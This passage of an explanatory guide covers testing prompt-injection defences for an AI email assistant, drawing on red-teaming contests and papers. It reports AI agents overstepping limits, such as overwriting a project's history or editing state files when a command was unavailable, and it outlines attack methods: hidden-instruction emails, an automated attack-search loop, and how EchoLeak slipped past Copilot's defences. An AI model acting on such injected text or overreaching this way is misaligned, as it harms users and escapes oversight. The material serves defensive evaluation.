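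To compare capability with resistance, the organisers ran a selection of successful attacks on each model and compared the average success rate with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They report a "non-negligible negative correlation", meaning that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but the pattern was inconsistent across individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in resistance. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but its resistance did not improve proportionately. Newer models were hardly more resistant than older ones. Extra reasoning before the answer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

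Some of the successful attacks were dubious. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent write French against its instructions, and one participant passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. The o3 model was added late, which may have inflated its success rate. These flaws add noise to the comparison, which tends to make a correlation harder to detect.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second contest, which is closer to the email assistant's problem because every attack came through outside content. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, where the agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful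 action and give the user a reply with no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still defeated Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

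The correlation between a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and the attack success rate was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. If capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. Taken at face value, −0.31 means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates. But with so few models, the usual calculation gives a wide range for the true correlation, from about −0.7, a strong tendency for capable models to resist attack, to about +0.3, a mild tendency the other way. Capability may still matter, but its link to resistance is too uncertain to rely on when choosing a model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

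Within one developer's range, more capable models tended to resist attacks better. Among the Claude models, the attack success rate fell as capability increased, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. These attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would have worked on it about 37% of the time, compared with at most 18% for Gemini 3 Pro.

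The most likely explanation is that developers train their newer and larger models harder to resist injection, so the resistance comes from that training rather than from capability itself. Dziemian and colleagues similarly think that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that buyers need comparative security tests to know the risks of different models.

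The contest's design limits what we can conclude from these rates. The organisers asked for the developers' filters to be switched off, so the rates describe models without some of the protection that real products have. They also turned off extended reasoning for most models, but the capability scores came from elsewhere and some may describe models with reasoning on, which would blur the correlation. Attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. However, attackers could not follow up a failed attack within the same conversation, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, though most models faced a similar number of people. The models date from 2025, and a later round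 could give a different correlation.

The 2026 contest also required concealment, used different scenarios and counted every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Comparing its rates with the 27.1% from 2025 therefore doesn't show that agents had become several times safer.

Attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time when rerun on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that picks a resistant model and tests it with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get an excellent result that does little to predict how the model will fare against attackers who have practised on it.

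A pilot would not have distinguished the best model in the contest from the worst. If one session in 100,000 had included an attack, and attacks had succeeded as often as they did against each model in the contest, the company's email assistant would have had a 99.8% chance of a clean pilot if built on Claude Opus 4.5 and a 95.8% chance if built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Harmless tests that still hold under attack

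Some results from cooperative testing still hold under attack. The clearest case is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model writes. The email assistant's permission check rejects any call to the send tool that includes an attachment. The check doesn't depend on the email's content or the reason for the call, so it works even if an attacker completely controls the model's output. In the terms used above, f(x) is zero for every input, so the sum is zero whichever inputs the attacker chooses. The same applies to a limit of 20 emails a day from one account. If the code blocks the 21st email during cooperative testing, it will also block it when the assistant has been hijacked.

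The guarantee covers only what the code enforces. The ban on attachments does not stop the assistant from pasting a confidential document into the body of a reply. The guarantee also depends on every email passing through the check. If a developer later adds a forwarding tool that bypasses the check, the old test result no longer applies. Herley similarly notes that formal proofs of security rest on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do. If an assumption is wrong, the first successful attack will reveal it.

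The results of the 2026 contest give a reason to rely on limits of this kind, although the contest did not test any. One attack template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several developers. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that designers should also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling which actions they take.

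A pilot can also show that the assistant is vulnerable to attack, if the text of an ordinary email causes it to do something wrong. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message ends with a colleague asking the reader to send the latest price list to a customer. The assistant prepares that email unasked, and the employee declines to confirm it and thinks no more of it. Nobody intended harm, but the assistant has treated a sentence in an email as an instruction from its user, which is all an attacker needs to begin.

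Such cases are easy to miss in the overall success rate. The pilot had a task success rate of 96%, which left about 2,000 failed sessions. Three cases like the price list would change the rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and a team that works through faults in order of frequency would reach them last. Someone should read all 2,000 failed sessions and pick out those in which the content of an email changed what the assistant did.

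## Testing the defence layers the pilot never triggered

The company has to trigger most of the email assistant's defence layers itself to test them. Reading the failed sessions may expose weaknesses in the model, but it reveals little about these layers. A sensible order is to list the layers, check that each one is connected, measure how often it misses attacks and how often it reacts to harmless input, switch it off and measure the whole assistant again, and then break the layer on purpose.

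### Listing the layers

Some companies publish a list of their defence layers that can serve as a template. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for a browser extension that lets Claude operate websites, lists the model's training, classifiers that scan incoming content, permissions, blocked sites, confirmations for risky actions, and an automatic check on each action. It also lists continuous attacks by human security researchers, but these test the other layers and don't stop attacks themselves.

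For each layer, the company should count how often the pilot set it off. The figures here are invented.

| Layer | What sets it off | Times in the pilot | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Instructions in an email | Unknown | Nothing, because the model leaves no record when it ignores an instruction |
| Filter | An email that resembles an attack | 500 | A false alarm rate of about 1% |
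| Permission check | A tool call that breaks a fixed rule | 4, all attachments | The rule on attachments works, and the other rules are untested |
| Confirmation request | Every attempt to send an email | 30,000 | Users see it, and they approved 98% of the emails |

The company should also write down what never reaches each layer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs commands and changes files on a user's computer, and by default it asks for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier, itself an LLM, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Tools that only read files skip this classifier, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo later.

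That second exemption mattered in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which bypass the classifier, so improving the classifier would not have caught them. When the agent was cleaning up old files and the usual command was unavailable, it often edited the files that record the system's state, which had much the same effect.

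### Checking that each layer is connected

If the pilot never set off a layer, either nothing hostile reached it or it wasn't running. For decades, people have used the EICAR test file to check that antivirus software is working. The file is harmless, but antivirus programs treat it as a virus by agreement. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that the file lets people test the software's response without real malware. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* offers the file for download. If it arrives intact, the user's protection is wrongly configured or doesn't follow industry practice.

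The test is deliberately narrow. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the file as a way to check that security software "has been installed and is active". A program that recognises the file may still miss most real viruses.

AI developers have had an equivalent. Claude's streaming classifiers can cut off an answer partway through, leaving the developer's own software to explain this to the user. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string of characters that forced such a refusal, so they could test how their product responded. Nick Frichette pointed out on the website Hacking the Cloud that anyone who could get the string into the text the model was reading could also force a refusal, and that the refusals might continue until the developer's software cleared the conversation. Anthropic's newer version of the page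 no longer lists the string.

The email company can avoid this problem by inventing its own trigger, keeping it secret and having the filter recognise it only in mail to a few test mailboxes. The trigger should arrive as a real email from an outside address, because calling the filter directly shows only that the filter works, not that the assistant calls it. The company should also send the trigger in the subject line, in hidden formatting and in a quoted message, since the filter may check only some of these.

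Someone then has to check what happens after the block. The assistant should stop or leave out the email, the user should get a message that makes sense, and the security team should find the event in its records. Recording the event is easy to get wrong. A refusal from Claude technically counts as a successful response, so Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates won't show it.

Fixed rules are easier to trigger. A short program can call the send tool with an attachment, or call it 21 times in a day, without involving the model. The model's training cannot be triggered directly, and the closest substitute is an email with a harmless instruction, such as to end the summary with an unusual word. Testing a sandbox, which is meant to isolate a program from everything outside it, requires a program inside that tries to get out. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations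 during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported a case in which misconfigured test environments lacked the isolation the testers had relied on.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

The pilot gives the company the filter's false-alarm rate but not its miss rate. Almost every pilot email was harmless, so almost every alarm was false, and the company only has to count the alarms. If one session in 100,000 were an attack, the 500 alarms would probably not include any real attacks. A missed attack raises no alarm, so its session looks like any other in the records, and nobody knows how many attacks there were to catch. To measure the miss rate, the company needs emails that it already knows to be attacks.

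If the employees agreed to it, the company can keep the pilot's emails and run them through the filter again whenever it adjusts the filter. Such a test would have shown, without disturbing any employees, that the strict filter stops 23% of harmless requests. The rate may be different for customers' mail, though. For instance, someone who works in computer security gets many harmless emails that quote attacks.

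Anthropic reported both error rates for auto mode, along with the source of each test set. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, using written reasoning.

| Test set | Source | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | Real use by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
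| Overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out | Synthetic, many of them disguised | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the false alarms from about 850 to 40 but roughly tripled the misses. A company that reported only the false alarms would seem to have improved its classifier with no drawback.

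The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and those nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch too. These actions were overreach by an agent trying to help, not attacks. For example, when asked to tidy up some proposed changes, the agent overwrote the project's history. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. Employees' ordinary use can supply cases like these, and Anthropic says it tuned the classifier to them, but it had to generate examples of attacks.

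On the independent test's deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with Anthropic's 17%. Even without the file edits that the classifier never saw, the miss rate was 70.3%, and the false alarm rate was 31.9%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes the difference to the different tasks and doesn't treat the two results as contradictory. That seems right, so a miss rate is informative only alongside a description of the test set. The email company should report a separate miss rate for each row of its threat model.

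Testers should withhold some attacks from the engineers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a second set that Anthropic never saw. On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the second set, nobody could have known whether the classifier had improved generally or only on the attacks Anthropic had seen. However, Apollo did not write the second set to defeat the strengthened version, and adaptive attacks have defeated many published filters that did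 well on fixed attack sets.

### Why most alarms are false

A filter that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. If one session in 100,000 includes an attack, the assistant's 10 million monthly sessions will include 100 attacks. The filter will catch 90 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

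In general, if p is the attack prevalence, c the share of attacks that the filter catches and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator unless f is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, by Axelsson, makes this argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders. It concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. The same is true of the email filter.

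| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Even if the filter caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would barely change. For about half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold, and a filter that judges free text is unlikely to do that without missing far more attacks.

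The company therefore can't ask people to investigate every alarm, and the assistant's automatic response must be tolerable when the alarm is false. Leaving out one email and continuing is usually tolerable. Anthropic made a similar choice for auto mode. After a block, Claude receives the classifier's reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm normally leads to one more attempt.

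The same argument applies to reports that a defence blocks many actions. Anthropic mentions that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". It may be, but false alarms alone could explain the figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

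### Switching a layer off

A filter can have a low miss rate and still add little if the model would have ignored most of the attacks anyway. To find out what a layer contributes, the company runs the same attacks on the whole assistant with the layer on and off. Suppose 35% of attacks succeed with the filter on, as in the piloted version, and 38% succeed with it off. The difference is 15 scenarios out of 500, which could be chance because a model's output varies from run to run. The company should repeat each scenario several times before deciding whether the filter helps.

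The test needs attacks that are strong enough to succeed when the layer is off. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each on several models. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. But when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, the average success rate was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, the result can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

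The same evaluation was more informative about Codex, OpenAI's competing tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review, so the review layer reduced the success rate by about 70%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of its review. A layer can also do very little. Anthropic found that the original safeguards in its browser extension lowered the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

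A layer may be worth keeping even if switching it off changes nothing, because it may be a backup for another layer that stops the same attacks. The company can check by switching both off.

### Making a layer fail

The filter is a separate program, so it can crash, become overloaded or take too long while the rest of the assistant keeps working. The assistant must then wait, stop or carry on without the filter. If nobody has chosen which it should do, it will follow a default setting.

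By default, a request to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service "still completes without content filtering" if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the same success code as a filtered one, and the only sign of the fault is an error message inside it, which Microsoft advises developers to look for. If a developer never checks for that message, the product would keep running unprotected for as long as the fault lasts. Few pilots would reveal this, because users have no reason to notice that a filter has stopped while the product still works.

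The company can test how the assistant handles a filter failure by shutting the filter down, delaying its output beyond the time limit and making it return nonsense, each time with a known attack in the mailbox. The safest response is for the assistant to stop whenever the filter fails, but then every filter outage also takes down the assistant, and a stranger who finds an email that crashes the filter can cause an outage at will. For this product, a reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to continue without any text from outside the company and tell the user so. The test should also show whether the filter recovers without help and whether anyone gets an alert.

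The fallback needs testing as well. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session. Asking for approval is a safeguard that relies on the user reading each request before answering it.

### What people approve

The email assistant's confirmation request relies on software to display the recipient and the text, and on the user's judgement to catch problems. The pilot's 30,000 confirmations tested the software thoroughly, but they may have weakened users' judgement, because the average employee saw 30 requests and nearly all of them were fine.

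In Claude Code, users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the later one. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands probably deserved approval. Users seem to check some requests more carefully than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions also begin with all permission prompts turned off.

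Planting a dangerous command gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

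People may do better in real life. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Those who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster. And Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, even if people caught dangerous commands at three times the measured rate, most would have got through.

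The email company can run a similar test with its own employees, after telling them that the pilot will include security exercises. A few confirmation requests would show a stranger as the recipient, and the assistant would send nothing even if the employee approved. Comparing how often employees approved these requests in the first and last weeks would show whether their attention had declined. If it had, the company could ask for confirmation less often, perhaps only when the recipient is new to the user, so that the requests are rare enough to notice.

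### Why the miss rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past all of them if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack which gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose that the filter, the model's training and the user each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in 1,000, succeeds. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 10% succeed, and the second and third layers add nothing.

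The general calculation uses the miss rate of each layer on the attacks that have already got past the earlier ones:

share that succeeds = (missed by the filter) × (of those, missed by the model's training) × (of those, missed by the user)

Misses are likely to coincide because the same property can defeat several layers. An email that reads like a routine request from a supplier contains little for the filter or the model to detect, and it leads to a reply that looks normal to the user. If the filter misses 10% of attacks, the model follows 60% of those, and the user approves 80% of the results, then 4.8% of attacks succeed (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8), which is 48 times the product of the separate miss rates. Attackers make this worse because they can revise an email that beats one layer but fails at the next, and try again.

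Layers of the same type are especially likely to fail together. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's in-house team of attackers, says that prompting a model to avoid risks and having a second model judge the first are only as reliable as the models themselves. The team often succeeded by making a harmful request look legitimate, for instance by claiming to be administrators. The team recommends starting with controls that no model enforces, such as limits on network connections.

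Anthropic tried to keep auto mode's layers separate. One layer scans what Claude reads and adds a warning if the content looks like an attack. Another, the classifier that approves actions, receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the content Claude has read or Claude's explanations, so an attacker's text can't influence it directly. This should make it less likely that both layers miss the same attack, but they still could, because an attack might lead Claude to propose an action that looks like something the user wanted.

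Multiplying the layers' miss rates also fails when an attack never reaches some of the layers. Chu claims as a theorem that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another part. Real layers overlap more than that suggests, since a permission check can block the result of an injection it cannot detect. But in the email assistant, an attack that falsifies a summary triggers neither the permission check nor the confirmation request, so their miss rates should be left out of the calculation.

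The company can measure how much the layers overlap only by testing them together. It runs each attack through the assistant and records what every layer would have done, even if an earlier layer has already stopped the attack. Anthropic's study of testers happens to allow this comparison between a person and a classifier, because both judged the same dangerous commands. Four of the entries below were calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

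| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%, rather than to the 9.5% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. The gap is small because the testers caught so few commands overall, but it should worry designers that testers were less likely to refuse the commands the classifier missed than the ones it caught.

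EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider extract data with a single email. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past three defences in the released product. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like ordinary office correspondence. A second defence removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. The third, a browser policy that blocked connections to unapproved sites, stopped an early form of the attack. A later form got around the policy by going through an approved Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses.

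The browser policy was fixed code, but its protection depended on its list of exceptions. The final attack kept everything that had already worked and changed only the part that the third defence had blocked. Someone working this way has to beat the three layers only one at a time, whereas multiplying their miss rates treats each attempt as a fresh draw against all of them. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs developed the attack and reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft completed its fix in May and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

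## Attacking the complete feature before launch

Before launch, the email company should have someone attack its assistant as persistently as Aim Labs attacked Copilot, with every defence layer switched on. Security teams call this red-teaming, an authorised attack meant to find a system's failures before real attackers do. The company can use a fixed list of attacks, an automated search, a team of experts or an open competition, in order of increasing cost and usually of increasing strength.

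### Fixed attack sets

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the defence, such as the company's 500 attack scenarios. It costs little to run, and because it stays the same, the company can use it to compare this week's version of the assistant with last week's. It is good for finding old weaknesses that have come back.

A test that uses only fixed attacks misses whatever an attacker would try next. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defended system behaves. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences against both kinds of attack on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded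 41.8% of the time. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Those two averages are not directly comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which the researchers had picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Some of the rise may therefore come from cases that were harder to defend. Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases is fairer, and the table does this for Qwen3-4B. The table's figures are averages over five fixed and six adaptive attacks.

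| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection | 3.5% | 12.5% |

On the fixed attacks, the three defences look equally good. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard apparently stopped none of the attacks that would have succeeded without a defence, while Meta-SecAlign still stopped more than half of them. The fixed set alone would not have helped a company choose among the three. Each adaptive figure comes from only 240 results, so differences of a few points mean little.

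The company can stop when it has run every attack on the list several times, because further runs only measure the same attacks more precisely. It should run the list again whenever it changes the assistant.

### Automated search

An automated search generates attacks and improves them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step loop for doing this. Suppose the testers want the email assistant to report a wrong delivery date.

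1. Propose: a language model writes several versions of a hostile email.
2. Score: the program puts each version in a test mailbox, runs the assistant and rates how close the summary came to the wrong date.
3. Select: it keeps the best versions, along with some that are unlike them, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.
4. Update: it shows the language model the selected versions, their scores and the assistant's responses, and the loop starts again.

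The score has to give credit for partial progress, because a score that recorded only success or failure would not guide the search until the first success. Nasr and colleagues had a second LLM rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and their search tried up to 800 emails or other texts per scenario. Another version, based on reinforcement learning, also adjusts the attacking model after each batch so that the model gets better at beating one particular defence.

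Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the responses. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an auditor to give a chosen vendor a high score. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every response, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues, for ICML 2026, gives 8.3% to 19.0%.)

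Jain and colleagues tested on three scenarios whether 15 tries beat one simply because there are more of them. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no such record won none of 36, so in those scenarios the advantage came from the feedback. When the defender could see the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. The email assistant keeps no memory between sessions, so an attacker can start again each time without arousing suspicion.

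An automated search finds more disguised and reworded attacks than anyone would write by hand. The search run by Nasr and colleagues tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and imitations of system logs, but they noticed no strategy that was new to them. A search also covers only the goal it was given, and its attacking model may refuse to write some attacks. The scenarios used by Jain and colleagues had no working tools, so they provide little evidence about attacks that unfold over several tool calls.

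Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, and results varied considerably between runs. Several separate runs of 200 attempts will therefore probably find more attacks than a single run of 800. The company can stop when new runs find only techniques it has already seen.

The company should add the successful attacks to its fixed set, though they may not work every time. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the sequences worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally worked on and 12% of the time on other models. The company should therefore run each saved attack several times, and build a new set if it changes models.

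### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used these methods against 12 published defences in a paper that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues reached 90% or more against ten of the 12. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025).

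| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep data and instructions apart | 100% |
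| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed the testing method in each defence's original paper. The figures for the filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it did instead of the user's, and that accuracy was about the same with no defence.

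PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of harmless tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard lowered that share by only two percentage points but stopped very few attacks. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter could hardly have blocked them without also blocking harmless mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

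The model behind the filter also made a difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 49% to 81% of the time, depending on the filter, and 75% with no filter. AgentDojo's standard attack text had failed against the same model in every case, with or without a defence, so a company that tested only that text would have found nothing to fix.

The study left out defences that plan every tool call before the model reads any outside text. Attacks on these defences would have failed in most of the scenarios, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, but because the study didn't test them, its results show the weakness of defences that depend on a model's judgement and aren't evidence against fixed limits like the email assistant's permission check.

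### Experts and open competitions

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison was uneven because the search ran once per scenario while many people tried each one. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

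A single expert may be no better than an automated search at reaching a stated goal. But experts are worth paying for because they can also find goals nobody had written down. One might notice that the assistant trusts text quoted in a colleague's email, or that two harmless functions together can leak a mailbox. What a small team misses depends on its habits, so the company should include outsiders. It can stop testing when the agreed days are over and the last few have produced only variations on known techniques. If new techniques are still appearing, it should pay for more days.

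An open competition brings in attackers with a wider range of habits, but they pursue whatever the rules reward. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encourages ingenuity but gives participants no reason to hide the attack from the user. The company would also have to build a public copy of the assistant with invented mailboxes.

The share of submissions that succeed is hard to interpret. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard in place. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the gap probably reflects who took part and how much practice they'd had. The number of beaten scenarios is also limited as a measure, because it doesn't show how hard the attackers had to work. In the scenario used to test MELON, the share of successful submissions against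 Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. MELON still counts as beaten, although it seems to have made an attack far more laborious.

A competition needs a fixed end date. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, so an organiser who waits for successful attacks to stop may wait indefinitely.

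### Whether an ordinary product faces such attackers

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and detailed feedback. When they attacked a filter, their search received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. They argue that a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker, and that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

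Unlike the testers, a stranger who emails one victim doesn't see the summary or the filter's decision, and may never learn whether the attack worked. The company can also close an account that sets off the filter 30 times in an afternoon, but these tests leave out that protection. Few criminals would use days of computing to attack one ordinary mailbox.

An attacker can practise on their own account, then send the finished attack to thousands of people. They may not need much computing power. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind a filter took a median of 21 to 46 attempts, depending on the filter. Only one of the four filters, Model Armor, is proprietary, so an attacker who guesses that a company uses one of the others can run a copy and read its score. The people in the competition succeeded in every scenario without knowing which defences they faced.

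The case for assuming that attackers can make many attempts is stronger than the case for assuming that they can see the filter's confidence score, because attackers can practise easily and one good attack can reach many users. The assumption about the score is realistic only if the filter is publicly available. The email company can test whether the score matters for its own filter by running the search for attacks with and without it. If attacks succeed only with the score, keeping the filter private gives real protection, at least until someone copies or steals it.

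### How a red-team result can mislead

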